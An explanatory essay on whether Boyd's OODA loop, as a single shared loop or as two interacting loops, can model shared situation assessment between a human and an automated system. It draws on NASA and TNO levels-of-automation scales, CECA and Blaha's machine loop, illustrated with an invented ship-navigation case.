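# The OODA loop as a model of joint human-machine decision-making, and what it misses about shared assessment

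## The OODA loop and the meaning of a shared assessment

The OODA loop is a model of how a person or an organisation makes decisions in a changing situation. The letters stand for observe, orient, decide and act, and the results of each action feed into the next round of observation. John Boyd (1927–1997), a United States Air Force fighter pilot and later colonel, developed the idea in the 1970s, first for air combat and then for war in general. Engineers and military planners now also apply it to human-autonomy teams, in which at least one person and at least one partly self-directed machine work on interdependent tasks towards a common goal. A ship's officer and a navigation system that steers around other traffic form such a team.

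In a human-machine team, the human and the machine each take in information and form a view of the situation. Their views may differ, and the difference may stay hidden until one of them acts. A model of joint decision-making should help a designer see where this can happen. Whether the OODA loop helps depends partly on the version used, because the familiar circular diagram leaves out most of what Boyd eventually drew.

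### From the circle to the diagram

The OODA loop is usually drawn as a cycle of four steps. A decision-maker collects facts (observe), makes sense of them (orient), chooses a course of action (decide), carries it out (act), and then starts again. The usual lesson is that whoever completes the cycle faster wins.

The emphasis on speed goes back to the loop's origin. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), a collection of Boyd's lectures with commentary, recounts that Boyd was struck by the flight tests of two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17, in the early 1970s. Calculations of the aircraft's energy had predicted a close contest, but the YF-16 won by a wide margin because it could change more quickly from one manoeuvre to another. In a 1975 briefing, Boyd generalised from this that to win, one should operate at a faster tempo than the adversary, or inside the adversary's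 time scales. Other writers trace the loop to dogfights in the Korean War, but Brown and Osinga cite a handwritten note by Boyd, in the margin of a critique, that names the YF-16 and YF-17 tests. The note is good evidence of what Boyd believed the source was, though earlier experience may have shaped what he noticed in the tests.

For about two decades, Boyd used the term "OODA loop" without defining it on paper. Chet Richards, a colleague who later drew the diagram for him, counted Boyd's uses of the term in Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025). In the 319 slides Boyd made before his last briefing, the term stands by itself on only five, and he defines it on none of them. Almost everywhere else it follows the word "inside", as in operating inside an opponent's loops.

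Popularisers, then, are not entirely to blame for the circle. Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* reports that as late as 1989 Boyd himself still described a linear process in which one step follows another. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* adds that this early form resembled the Shewhart/Deming cycle, the plan-do-check-act routine of industrial quality control.

The full diagram dates from 1995, although some accounts point to 1996. Richards received a pencil draft by post early in 1995, and he and Boyd then exchanged versions for months. In his introduction to Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), Grant Hammond dates *The Essence of Winning and Losing*, the briefing that contains the diagram, to 28 June 1995, as do Brown and Osinga. Richards remembers that Boyd finished his revisions by January 1996, so the later date marks the last changes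 to the briefing as a whole.

A printing error cut off part of Boyd's drawing of the loop in the 2018 edition, but Air University's *Errata* prints it in full. Observation takes in outside information, unfolding circumstances, the unfolding interaction with the environment, and feedback from the agent's earlier decisions and actions. Observation feeds forward into orientation, orientation into decision, and decision into action. Boyd labelled decision a "hypothesis" and action a "test". In his lectures he compared the loop to scientific work, where a guess about the world has little value until someone tests it.

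The diagram differs most from the circle in two more arrows, both labelled "implicit guidance and control", which run from orientation directly to observation and to action. The first shows that what an agent already knows and expects guides where it looks and what it notices. The second shows that an agent can act without passing through the decision box, as a practised driver brakes before thinking about it. Richards explains in Slightly East of New that the briefing starts from an "implicit repertoire", the practices that people must make intuitive because urgent situations leave no time to work them out. Boyd drew the loop to show where that repertoire comes from and how it changes.

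### Why orientation comes first

Orientation is the stage in which an agent interprets what it has observed in the light of what it already knows and expects. The 1995 diagram divides it into five components, which Brown and Osinga explain roughly as follows:

- Genetic heritage, the body and brain a person inherits. Brown stretches this to physical condition, so that lack of sleep or a hangover also counts.
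- Cultural traditions, from the childhood household and the nation to the habits of a workplace.
- Previous experiences, a person's own and those taken over from others, for instance by studying military history.
- New information, both what the agent notices at the moment and what it learns about developments in its field.
- Analysis and synthesis, the work of taking old and new information apart and recombining it. Boyd's favourite image was the snowmobile, which somebody put together from parts of earlier machines.

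Boyd connected each of the five factors that shape orientation to every other. Richards recalls that he hesitated for some time over the arrows, especially those leading into genetic heritage, before settling on solid lines throughout. *Organic Design for Command and Control* (Boyd, 2026), a posthumous edition of a briefing last printed in 1987, lists only four factors: genetic heritage, cultural tradition, previous experiences and unfolding circumstances. By 1995 Boyd had moved unfolding circumstances to observation and added new information as well as analysis and synthesis.

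Boyd consistently treated orientation as the most important stage. In the 1987 briefing he called it the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the main effort, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. An error in orientation therefore spreads to every other stage. His lectures, which Brown and Osinga transcribe, illustrate this with everyday examples. Someone who rereads a book after four or five years notices different things in it. When twenty people pass a message along a row, the last version is very different from the first, even though they all try to get it right, because each person stresses some parts and plays down others.

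The effect also compounds, because somebody whose orientation is out of date misreads the first events, acts on the misreading, and is further behind when the next events arrive. Boyd's historical example was the Allied deception before the Normandy landings of 1944. German commanders expected the invasion at the Pas de Calais, and by his account they kept their armies there for more than thirty days after the landings began. More reports from Normandy did not help them much as long as they believed the landings were a diversion.

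### Opponents, and one's own side

Boyd devised the loop for contests. Getting inside an adversary's loop means changing the situation too quickly or unpredictably for the adversary to make sense of it, until the adversary's observations and actions no longer match events. Brown and Osinga insist that relative tempo and changes of rhythm mattered more to Boyd than raw speed, and that above the tactical level he cared mainly about the ability to adapt. In each case, the aim is for one side to understand the situation better than the other.

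Boyd was also concerned with understanding within one side. He opened *Organic Design* with American failures of command, including the evacuation of Saigon and Desert I, the failed 1980 attempt to rescue hostages from Iran. He complained that the institutional response was always more hardware, such as sensors, satellites, computers and display devices. He wanted commanders and subordinates to have "a similar implicit orientation" instead. They would acquire it by going through the same variety of situations together, watching each other as well as the events. This shared experience would give them similar mental images, which would build trust and allow them to leave much unsaid. Communicating less would save time and give an enemy less to intercept.

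Boyd said in a lecture that people who work together grow more alike in their orientation without ever becoming the same, and he saw value in the remaining differences. He described two groups, one that has seen pyramids only from the side and one that has seen them only from above. The first takes a pyramid for a triangle and the second for a square with crossing diagonals, and each concludes that the other has no idea what a pyramid is. Both descriptions are correct as far as they go, and the disagreement ends when somebody works out how they fit together.

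Boyd also did not suppose that shared experience would make checking unnecessary. *Organic Design* includes a passage by the historian Martin van Creveld on the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish in the war of June 1967. Besides receiving the ordinary reports, Gavish spent much of his time with subordinate units or listening in on their radio networks. Once he heard an "entirely false" impression of the battle forming at a brigadier's headquarters and was able to correct it. Officers of the same army, fighting the same battle with working radios, had come to understand it differently, and correcting the error depended on a commander who could hear how others were interpreting events.

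In *Patterns of Conflict*, his longest briefing, Boyd gives each level of command its own loop rather than treating an army as a single one. The higher the level, the longer its loop takes. The quick loops at lower levels have to fit within the slower, larger pattern above them, or the army loses its cohesion.

How much of this applies to machines is uncertain. The bonds in *Organic Design* form between people, and Boyd offered them as an alternative to technical solutions. A navigation system has no cultural traditions or past in the ordinary sense. Its designers' assumptions, its stored charts and the data used to tune it have to take their place, and the officer working with it may know little about any of them. But Boyd labelled his diagram a sketch, and Richards wrote his explanation for people who were already adapting it to their own purposes. Extending the loop to machines is consistent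 with the model, provided the extension includes something that serves as the machine's orientation.

### From situation awareness to shared assessment

Orientation covers everything from a person's genes to the latest radio message, so it is too broad to define exactly when two agents agree. Human factors research has a narrower term, situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an American engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defines it by three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what they will do next. Boyd used "orientation" for both the process of interpreting and the resulting picture, whereas Endsley calls the process situation assessment and the resulting state of knowledge situation awareness.

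Endsley defines shared situation awareness in a team as the degree to which members have the same awareness of only the things that more than one of them needs to know. For example, a ship's engineer and its navigator need the same understanding of whether the engine can deliver full power in the next ten minutes, but they do not need to know all the same things about the engine room.

An invented case illustrates the definition. A ship's officer and an automatic navigation system receive the same radar track, which shows a vessel ahead slowing from twelve knots to four. The system classifies the vessel as giving way and plans to hold course. The officer knows that fishing boats work this bank in the evening, expects the vessel to put out nets, and wants to turn. Both have the same figures and agree at the level of perception, but they disagree about what the slowing means and what will happen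 next.

Now suppose that the officer and the system both classify the vessel as a fishing boat and both would turn to starboard. The display shows the vessel's track but not how the system has classified it or which way the system would turn. The officer cannot tell that they agree, so she switches the system off and steers by hand, losing its help with the rest of the traffic. On another evening she might wrongly assume that they agree and leave the system running. Under Endsley's definition, awareness is fully shared in the first case, because the definition measures how closely the two pictures match. Her wider work does cover the displays and conversations that teammates use to align their pictures, but the pictures can also match by luck without them.

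A usable standard for joint work therefore requires more than a match between the human's and the machine's views. The two have a *shared assessment* when their views are compatible on the points their joint task depends on and they can detect and repair a mismatch. Compatible views need not be identical. The officer may see a fishing boat while the system classifies it only as a slow vessel that holds its course, and that is enough for steering clear. The ability to detect and repair a mismatch is the stricter requirement. Each side's view must be made visible to the other, with enough time to act on what that reveals.

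### Failure modes and hazards

In safety engineering, a failure mode is a specific way a component or an exchange can go wrong, such as a radar display that freezes and keeps showing an old position. A hazard is a system state that leads to harm under unfavourable conditions. For the ship, one hazard is a course that passes too close to another vessel, and the harm is a collision if the other vessel fails to move away. Hazard analysis is the systematic search, before any accident, for such states and the ways a system can get into them. The frozen display may put the ship into the hazardous state, but so may an officer and a navigation system that both work as intended and interpret the same radar track differently. A search limited to broken parts would miss this difference in interpretation. In one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts look for unsafe control actions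 whether or not any part has failed.

The circle has no obvious place for that second route. It has one box for interpretation, and anyone who puts both the person and the machine in that box is assuming that they agree. If each has its own loop, there are two orientation boxes, and agreement depends on something that passes between them. Some researchers would place awareness in the whole system of people and devices, whose members may properly hold different parts of it. Some safety engineers would start from a model of control instead of a model of decision. These positions differ on where a shared assessment would appear in a loop model.

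## The case for one loop divided between person and machine

A ship's officer and navigation system may interpret a vessel ahead differently, but the ship can only turn or hold its course. Because their work ends in one action, the simplest model treats it as one decision, with a single OODA loop whose stages they divide between them. The system might gather the radar tracks and predict where each vessel is heading, while the officer chooses a course and takes the helm.

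Armies have long described command in much this way. *Appendix A* of an older US Army manual on command and control describes an OODA cycle in which commanders observe through reconnaissance, information systems and reports from other headquarters. They then orient themselves using estimates that their staff keep up to date and a common operational picture, a display of the situation that several headquarters share. Many people and devices contribute, but the commander still makes the decisions. A machine that interprets radar tracks would be one more contributor.

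A single loop also has practical advantages. There is no need to explain how two decisions become one action, and every stage has an owner whom an investigator can identify afterwards. Engineers can also break the vague question of how autonomous a system should be into smaller ones that they can answer before building anything.

### A level of automation for each stage

Many engineers first measured automation on a ten-level scale, which the American engineer Thomas Sheridan set out in a 1992 book. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if a human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (2003), the NASA engineers Proud, Hart and Mrozinski observed that this scale mixes two questions. Levels 2 to 4 concern who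 makes the choice, and levels 5 to 9 concern how the choice turns into action.

Sheridan himself took part in a revision. With Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens he published *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), which divides any task, whoever performs it, into four kinds of work:

- Information acquisition: sensing, monitoring and bringing information to a person's attention.
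- Information analysis: processing the data and making predictions from them.
- Decision and action selection: choosing what the system should do in the light of the analysis.
- Action implementation: carrying out the choice. The levels here include a computer that asks for authority to proceed and one that allows a human to override it.

Each kind of work can have its own level of automation. If the officer chooses the course and steers, the ship's navigation system would rate high on acquisition and analysis, which it does unaided, and low on decision and action. A single score would fall somewhere in the middle and hide the difference.

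Proud and his colleagues were building a prototype flight manager for spacecraft, called SMART, and had already sorted its functions into monitoring, analysing, deciding and acting. They adopted Boyd's terms because his diagram adds feedback and implicit control to the four stages. Feedback mattered because a decision may lead to a request for more data instead of an action. They took implicit control to mean the spacecraft's ordinary guidance system, which keeps flying the programmed course until a person or the flight manager intervenes. This is a reasonable machine counterpart to the practised responses Boyd had in mind.

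In their scheme, orienting means deriving a list of options through analysis, prediction and interpretation. They did not adopt the five components of Boyd's orientation, which was a standing outlook that affects every other stage. Because their version is a task with an output, one party can hand that output to another, so the loop can be divided.

### The NASA scale at work

The engineers developed their scale for NASA's planned Orbital Space Plane. In the Apollo programme, flight controllers on the ground made most of the decisions because the computers were slow and had little memory. NASA kept this arrangement for the Space Shuttle, largely to save money. Proud and colleagues argued against continuing it, because some decisions on which a crew's survival depends must be made in a split second and because NASA also wanted to send the new vehicle up empty as a rescue craft. Others thought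 the arrangement could continue because there were so few launches each year. But Proud and colleagues also objected that the research literature tended to treat complete autonomy as the goal of every system. They found that cost and trust usually keep real systems between full human control and complete autonomy.

Their scale has eight levels for each OODA stage. Four of them show how it works:

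| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Computer gathers and filters data and displays nothing | Computer interprets the data and hides the result | Computer ranks the options and hides the ranking | Computer acts and allows no human interaction |
| 6 | Computer gathers, filters and prioritises what it displays | Computer interprets the data and shows all results | Computer shows a shortened ranking with reasons | Computer acts, informs the human and allows an override afterwards |
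| 4 | Computer displays everything and highlights what is relevant | Computer analyses and predicts, human interprets | Both rank the options, and the computer's ranking comes first | Computer allows a fixed time for a veto, then acts |
| 2 | Human gathers the data, computer stands by | Human analyses and interprets, computer stands by | Human ranks the options and may use the computer as a tool | Human acts, computer stands by |

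Designers, programmers and operators place a function on the scale by answering 35 questions about it, most of them on five-point scales. An early version combined all the answers into one number, but the team dropped this because people may distrust a function that would be cheap to automate, or trust one that would cost too much. The questionnaire now yields a trust limit, the highest level at which people would trust the function, and a cost/benefit limit, the level at which automating it pays best. The lower of the two determines the design, unless the team can raise it, for example by training users or cutting costs.

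The notes to the questionnaire several times use the example of the decision to abort on the launch pad and take the crew away from the vehicle before lift-off. This function is highly critical to the crew's safety. It is also highly repetitive, because the computer has to evaluate it in every cycle, and repetition counts in favour of automation in the tool because bored people make mistakes. Operators may also require the power to override an abort decision, which restricts the function to levels that permit it. The team's sample results give it a trust limit of 5.84 and a cost/benefit limit of 6.50, so trust is the tighter constraint. The trust limit is just under level 6, at which the computer ranks the options and displays a short list with its reasons.

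The sample results treat the rest of the pad abort as three further functions, one for each remaining stage:

| Function | Stage | Trust limit | Cost/benefit limit | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad abort monitor | Observe | 4.00 | 7.38 | 4.00 |
| Pad abort evaluation | Orient | 5.74 | 6.25 | 5.74 |
| Pad abort decision | Decide | 5.84 | 6.50 | 5.84 |
| Pad abort execution | Act | 6.76 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

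These rows describe one loop in which the person and the computer divide the work differently at each stage. The computer displays all the data and highlights what matters, does most of the interpreting, explains its ranking, and then acts without waiting for approval. From level 6 upwards, a human can override only after execution. A launch abort cannot be reversed partway through, so any useful disagreement has to come earlier, while the computer is still evaluating and ranking.

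The decimals suggest more precision than the method had. The team had not yet calibrated its algorithms, so a questionnaire score of 5 did not necessarily correspond to level 5, and the numbers mainly showed which functions leaned towards more automation. The same level also carries different costs and training needs in different columns. In the sample, 29 of the 30 observing functions, from checking a landing site to monitoring fuel, have a trust limit of exactly 4.00, so the pad abort monitor's figure probably reflects how the tool scores observation more than anything about pad aborts. NASA still went on to create a successor, the Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool, to set levels for crewed spacecraft. *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions*, a thesis on the later Crew Exploration Vehicle, describes this tool.

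### Mixed levels in a fleet of uncrewed boats

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, keeps the NASA scale's eight levels and adds a name and a loop status to each. The names, such as "task delegation" for level 4 and "goal delegation" for level 6, are meant to let engineers, commanders and policy-makers discuss the levels without memorising numbers. The human "is the loop" at level 1, is in the loop at levels 2 to 4, is on the loop (supervising and able to intervene) at levels 5 to 7, and is out of the loop at level 8.

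The team tried the framework on a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. It built one interface for level 4 and another for level 6, and two naval experts used them in a scenario that escalated from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither level was clearly preferred, because each had strengths in different situations. The team then designed a version that combines the two levels, and two other experts evaluated it. In this version, the system gathers and prioritises detections by itself. It suggests what they might be and explains why, and the operator can open less filtered data to check. The system also ranks possible actions, and the operator can overrule it. It carries out routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats clear of one another, without approval, but needs the operator's approval for anything critical to safety or likely to escalate a conflict.

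The experts preferred different levels for different stages, which supports the basic idea of the NASA scale. But there were only four of them, and their preferences are weak evidence of how well crews would perform with such a system.

Van Tuijn and colleagues list "shared understanding" as one advantage of the mixed design, arguing that operators can inspect the details while benefiting from the system's interpretation. They list mode confusion, in which an operator misunderstands who is in control, as one disadvantage. They also warn that operators may rely too much on a system that does most of the observing and orienting, or intervene late. This risk applies to critical actions, which the system takes after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out. If an operator lets the countdown expire, the boat acts the same way whether they agreed with the system's interpretation,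 misunderstood it or never looked at it.

### Enriching the loop from within

Other researchers kept the single loop but thought it described too little of what happens inside the stages. Blaha reviews their versions in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* before proposing a separate loop for the machine. Most of the complaints she reports are that the loop names the stages without specifying the processes needed to program them.

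Robert Rousseau and Richard Breton's modified OODA loop, or M-OODA (2004), replaces the four stages with modules called Data-Gathering, Situation-Understanding, Action-Selection and Action-Implementation. Each module has a process, a state and a control. On a ship, for example, the process in Situation-Understanding might be classifying radar tracks, the state might be the current list of classified vessels, and the control might be a rule for when to stop refining the list and pass it on. With these components specified, the loop can run inside a software agent.

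Rousseau and Breton also wanted modules that could represent teamwork, so their version can include a second agent. One member might run Situation-Understanding and another Action-Selection, or both might work on the same module. Shared understanding would then most naturally be represented by a module's state, the picture the team has reached so far. But a process, a state and a control are not enough to show whether two members interpret that picture the same way. If the officer and the navigation system both add to the list of vessels, it can contain the entry "slow vessel ahead" while one of them predicts nets and the other predicts that the vessel will give way. To show the difference, a modeller would have to record a separate state for each member and add a step that compares the states.

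Boyd stressed tempo, but his diagram does little to explain how people decide when time is critical. Breton and Rousseau's cognitive version, C-OODA (2005), addresses this gap by adding the mental processes by which a decision-maker makes sense of events and becomes aware of the situation. Tim Grant's "rationally reconstructed" loop of the same year does something similar. Both add detail to a single decision cycle, but as Blaha describes them, neither introduces a second agent whose view might differ.

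In his dynamic OODA loop (2005), the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer corrected the loop's treatment of time by adding explicit delays. He combined Boyd's stages with a model of dynamic decision-making, in which a decision-maker tries to control something that keeps changing. A large ship, for example, answers its rudder slowly. An officer who has ordered a turn and sees no effect may order a sharper one, and by the time the first order takes hold, the ship is turning too far. A diagram without delays doesn't show this risk. Delays also matter when two partners share a task, since one may be judging the result of an action that the other has already corrected. But Brehmer's loop still describes only one controller and its effects on the world.

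### Bryant's alternative

David Bryant, a researcher at Defence Research and Development Canada, thought such repairs did not go far enough. In *Modernizing Our Cognitive Model* (2004), he proposed the Critique-Explore-Compare-Adapt (CECA) loop, and he published a journal version in 2006. CECA's main addition is a pair of mental representations. The conceptual model is the plan, or "how you want it to be" in Bryant's words. It is a series of desired states leading from the start of an operation to its goal. The situation model represents how things currently are, limited to whatever could affect the plan.

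Suppose that the ship's plan is to cross a fishing bank before dark while staying a mile from other traffic. The four phases then run as follows:

- Critique: the crew asks what would make the plan untenable. One answer is a vessel that stops across the ship's path.
- Explore: the crew looks for evidence on that point, for instance by turning a camera on the vessel ahead. Bryant calls such a targeted search a "directed telescope", a term he takes from Martin van Creveld. Meanwhile a filter monitors other incoming data and lets through whatever else might matter.
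- Compare: the crew sets the updated situation model against the plan. The vessel has slowed to four knots, although the plan assumed that it would move on.
- Adapt: the crew ignores the discrepancy, changes the means (a detour to starboard) or changes the goal (crossing in the morning).

In CECA, action continues throughout under the guidance of the plan, rather than being a phase of the loop. The loop runs at the same time and checks whether the plan still holds. Evidence against the plan counts for more than evidence for it, because only contrary evidence gives a reason to change course.

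Bryant intended CECA for whole command organisations, in which one conceptual model serves everybody, although any individual may know only part of it. Members need to understand accurately at least the parts that their own actions can affect. A short written or graphical plan helps only if its readers already share enough concepts and values to interpret it the same way. In his slides, Bryant prefers shared mental models to shared awareness as a basis for teamwork, because awareness is very limited and different people need to be aware of different things.

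Of the enriched loops, CECA has the most developed account of common understanding, but the members share mainly the plan. The officer and the navigation system could agree completely on crossing the bank before dark and still disagree about what the slow vessel will do. CECA compares the situation with the plan, but it doesn't compare the members' pictures of the situation with each other. Its critique phase could help indirectly, because asking whether the vessel ahead might stop would draw attention to their disagreement. Bryant wrote with people in mind, and it is harder to say whether a machine has the common concepts and values he requires.

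### Replacement or refinement?

Bryant meant CECA to replace the OODA loop, which he considered accurate only at a more general level. He argued that the loop lists the stages of a decision without explaining how to perform them, and that it leaves out plans and goals, so its commander only reacts to events. In his view, it also suggests that understanding builds up from incoming data, although psychologists have shown that prior knowledge directs what people perceive. He thought this impression had encouraged armies to buy more sensors when their commanders needed help deciding what to look for. He also objected that putting action last makes decision-making look more linear than it is in war, where many activities go on at once.

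Some of this criticism applies to the circle but not to Boyd's full diagram. The full diagram has an arrow from orientation back to observation, which already allows for prior knowledge, and Bryant's slides reproduce a version with that arrow. Its labels "hypothesis" and "test" also anticipate the critical thinking that Bryant wanted to add. Bryant dated the loop to the mid-1950s, about two decades too early, and called it outdated partly for that reason. The objection about plans is stronger, because a commander's goals can enter Boyd's diagram only as part of orientation, where they are easy to overlook, while CECA has a separate box for them.

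Admirers of the loop value its generality. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who praised its "elegant simplicity" and wide application and ranked it as a grand theory. Engineers need a more specific model. In *Comparing OODA & other models as Operational View C2 Architecture*, Grant and Kooter (2005) considered the loop a leading candidate for describing how a command system operates, because armed forces had in effect already accepted it as their standard process. They added that Boyd himself was interested in strategy, not the architecture of such systems.

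Blaha concludes from their comparison and from a 2006 review by Azuma, Daily and Furmanski that the competing models have more similarities than differences. Their stages often correspond one to one. M-OODA's four modules match the four kinds of work in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens almost word for word, and Joseph Wohl's 1981 model goes from stimulus to hypothesis to option to response. CECA fits less neatly because it keeps action outside the loop, but it also includes gathering information, interpreting it and choosing a response.

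This reply weakens the case for discarding the loop, since a designer who switched to another model would keep most of the same stages. It gives less support to the idea that one loop can represent a human-machine team. The models are alike partly because, as Blaha also observes, they all describe decision cycles centred on humans. If none of them separates what the human thinks from what the machine has computed, their similarity is not evidence that the separation is unnecessary.

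### Performing a stage and understanding its result

The main objection to dividing one loop is that an allocation table records who performs each stage, but not whether the other party understands the result. Suppose the ship's navigation system works at level 6 for orienting, so that it interprets the radar tracks and shows every result. The display labels the vessel ahead as giving way. The officer, who expects that vessel to put out nets, sees the label and overrides the steering. This works at first, but the override changes only the ship's course, so the system still classifies the vessel as giving way and may propose returning to the original track a minute later. The system also has no record of what the officer believes, so it could not warn her if she had misjudged the vessel.

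In Boyd's view of orientation, whoever filters the data has already judged what is relevant. If the system gathers and filters the data while the officer interprets it, the table assigns orientation to the officer, but she interprets only what the system has selected. At level 7 she depends on the system even more, because the computer displays an interpretation only when it fits a context that programmers defined before the voyage. The programmers have therefore already decided which disagreements she can notice.

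Defenders of the single loop have a good answer to part of this. The NASA scale specifies what the human sees as well as who does the work, as its level 6 for orienting and deciding shows. The questionnaire also includes direct questions about whether a human can form a mental model of how the function works and what its output means, how much a person must understand to judge when an override is necessary, and whether that person could then produce a better solution.

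Another question is how far a human would have to infer what the computer "really meant", and Proud and colleagues illustrate it with a case much like the officer's. During ascent, data show that an engine will shut down in twenty seconds, and the computer selects Morón in Spain as the emergency landing site. Its selection leaves out the thrust the engine will deliver before it shuts down and the secondary engines that will then ignite. A human who allows for both knows that Zaragoza is the better choice. Twenty seconds later, the computer switches to Zaragoza. On the questionnaire, a function that requires this much inference counts as hard to automate. In another of its examples, a tool rated a landing site with a single number that users had to compare with 1. They found the idea foreign and did not trust it.

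The Dutch framework applies the same concern to the system's operation. Its mixed design requires the system to explain why it interprets a detection as it does, and operators to be trained to judge such explanations. A designer who uses these tools conscientiously will therefore have thought about whether the human can understand the machine.

The answer is weaker once the system is running. The NASA questionnaire is used to predict whether people will generally understand a function. That prediction goes into a weighted score, in which good answers on other questions, such as the computer's accuracy, can offset a poor one on understanding. An officer cannot use the questionnaire to check whether she has understood a particular classification. Nearly all its questions about understanding concern the human's understanding of the machine, although either side may hold the better view.

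A defender could add the missing exchanges as functions, with levels like the others. The system would report how it has classified a vessel, accept the officer's correction, and ask her what she expects the vessel to do. Interdependence analysis, which starts from what teammates need from one another, would lead a designer to similar requirements. These additions would make the single loop much better at supporting a shared assessment. The designer would also have to record the officer's interpretation and the system's separately, because a correction has to pass from one to the other, and a loop with a single orientation box has room for only one.

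## The case for two interacting loops

In 2018, Leslie Blaha, a cognitive scientist then at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, proposed a model in which human and machine each run a complete OODA loop and exchange information. The machine therefore has its own orientation stage. The officer's expectation that the vessel ahead will put out nets and the system's prediction that it will give way belong in separate orientation stages, and a designer can ask what information passes between them.

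Blaha wrote for military planners who expected machines to become teammates that reason and take the initiative on their own. She wanted planners to be able to think through a machine's decisions as they already did a person's. Boyd meant getting inside another agent's loop for use against opponents, but Blaha thought it could also help predict when an ally will make a mistake or need support.

### A loop for the machine

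Blaha's machine loop keeps the layout of Boyd's full diagram, including the feedback and the arrows for implicit guidance and control. It describes in general terms how a machine gets from data to action, and she did not intend it as a program that imitates human thought. One loop can represent a single robot or many algorithms running on several computers.

The machine observes through sensors and network connections, and it continuously monitors its own activity. In the decide stage, it selects among responses that its programmers provided or that it has learned, and it may make several decisions in a single pass. Most of its actions are internal and change how it processes data before displaying it to the user, but it can also turn a camera or move a vehicle.

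The largest difference from the human loop lies in orientation, where Blaha replaced three of Boyd's five components and kept the names of the other two:

| Boyd's component | Machine counterpart | What the counterpart covers |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic heritage | Chip architecture | The physical organisation of the hardware, with its trade-offs in speed and capability |
| Cultural traditions | Operating system | The structure of the software, and the formats and programming languages it works with |
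| Previous experiences | Machine intelligence | Algorithms, learned parameters, databases and formal descriptions of the subject |
| New information | New information | Sensor feeds and changes in the state of the machine's own algorithms |
| Analysis and synthesis | Analysis and synthesis | Combining results from different programs and parallel processes |

Some of these counterparts are more useful than others for finding disagreements. An operating system affects which programs can exchange data, but it has little to do with why a navigation system expects a slowing vessel to give way. That expectation comes almost entirely from machine intelligence, which includes the system's charts, its rules and the data its developers used to tune it. A designer looking for possible disagreements would have to divide that component further. The designer would also have to divide a machine that consists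 of many algorithms, because its route planner and collision warning may make different predictions about the same vessel, while the diagram shows one orientation for both.

### A model of the user inside the machine

Blaha then added a sixth component, Human Models, to the machine's orientation and connected it in both directions to the other five. It contains formal models of the person who works with the machine. Some predict what people perceive and decide during a task, such as models written in ACT-R, a long-established computer framework for simulating human thinking. Others describe the body, including how fatigue or lack of oxygen affects it. These models let the machine make predictions about its user as well as itself and its surroundings.

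Her example is a future fighter aircraft. Engineers already know how to interpret the more than 1,000 data streams about the aircraft's state. To interpret the pilot's state, the aircraft would need several more models: one to identify from the controls which manoeuvre the pilot is flying, one to estimate her risk of losing consciousness, one to detect from her voice whether she is calm, and one to estimate whether she trusts the uncrewed aircraft flying beside her.

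Blaha saw this as an advantage only the machine can have, since nobody can program a person to reason like a computer. She left open how to combine the models of the pilot with models of the aircraft, and how to explain the results to the pilot and to commanders on the ground.

### Concurrent and integrated loops

Blaha connected the two loops in two ways. In the concurrent arrangement, human and machine work independently and in parallel, and send each other messages. The idea comes from computer science, where concurrent processes are separate programs that run at the same time. A year earlier, Blaha and Jasper, in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teams with Process Algebras*, had described such teams in a formal notation for processes that interact by passing messages. They named four conditions, which Blaha's proposal expanded to seven characteristics that human-machine teams usually have:

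1. Human and machine are independent processes.
2. They have at least one goal in common.
3. They share some tasks and divide others according to skills and resources.
4. They communicate over noisy channels.
5. They have no shared memory.
6. They share no processing resources.
7. They handle information in different processing languages.

In the slides for her talk, *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Decision Making* (2018), Blaha distinguishes three kinds of team that the notation can describe. In a sequential composition, control passes back and forth, as in a power grid control station. In an input/output composition, one side waits for the other's output, as a thermostat waits for its owner to choose a temperature. In a merge composition, written H||M, both work at once and the system must pool their contributions before acting. Her examples include film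 recommendations and pinball.

A ship with an officer and a navigation system needs a merge composition, because it can steer only one course at a time. The notation marks where the two decisions come together, which partly answers the objection that two loops don't explain how two decisions become one action. But it gives no rule for combining the decisions. If the officer chooses to turn and the system selects the current course, someone still has to decide which choice prevails, and they can do that without finding out why the choices differ.

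In the integrated arrangement, one agent observes the output of the other's action. Blaha had in mind work such as operating satellites or defending computer networks, where people see only what the machine presents. An officer steering the ship from ashore would be in the same position. Blaha recommended that such a machine show the person its decisions as well as its actions. Advocates of transparent automation and explainable AI ask for the same thing, and she noted that they too assume that human and machine interpret and decide separately.

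The integrated loop stops if either agent is absent. A flexible design could then fall back on the concurrent arrangement, for instance while one operator hands over to the next. The machine would keep running but would miss any change it could learn about only from a person.

### One message, from the system to the officer

The concurrent arrangement is easiest to assess by following a single message:

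1. The navigation system classifies the vessel ahead as giving way and decides to hold course.
2. It keeps the rudder steady and puts a line on the display: "Holding course, vessel ahead giving way."
3. The officer is on the radio to the harbour. When she next looks at the display, the message enters her observation as outside information, together with the radar picture and the view from the window.
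4. She interprets it. Because she knows the fishing bank, she takes it as a sign that the system has misclassified a fishing boat.
5. She decides to turn to starboard and moves the helm.
6. The helm order reaches the system as an observation, which the system has to interpret in turn.

Blaha identified two possible delays on this route, one before the message reaches the officer and another before the officer uses it in a decision. Blaha also saw a benefit in these delays, because each agent can work at its own pace. An uncrewed aircraft in defended airspace, for example, may have to operate for some time before it can safely transmit anything. But if one agent is waiting for a reply, the delay holds up the work.

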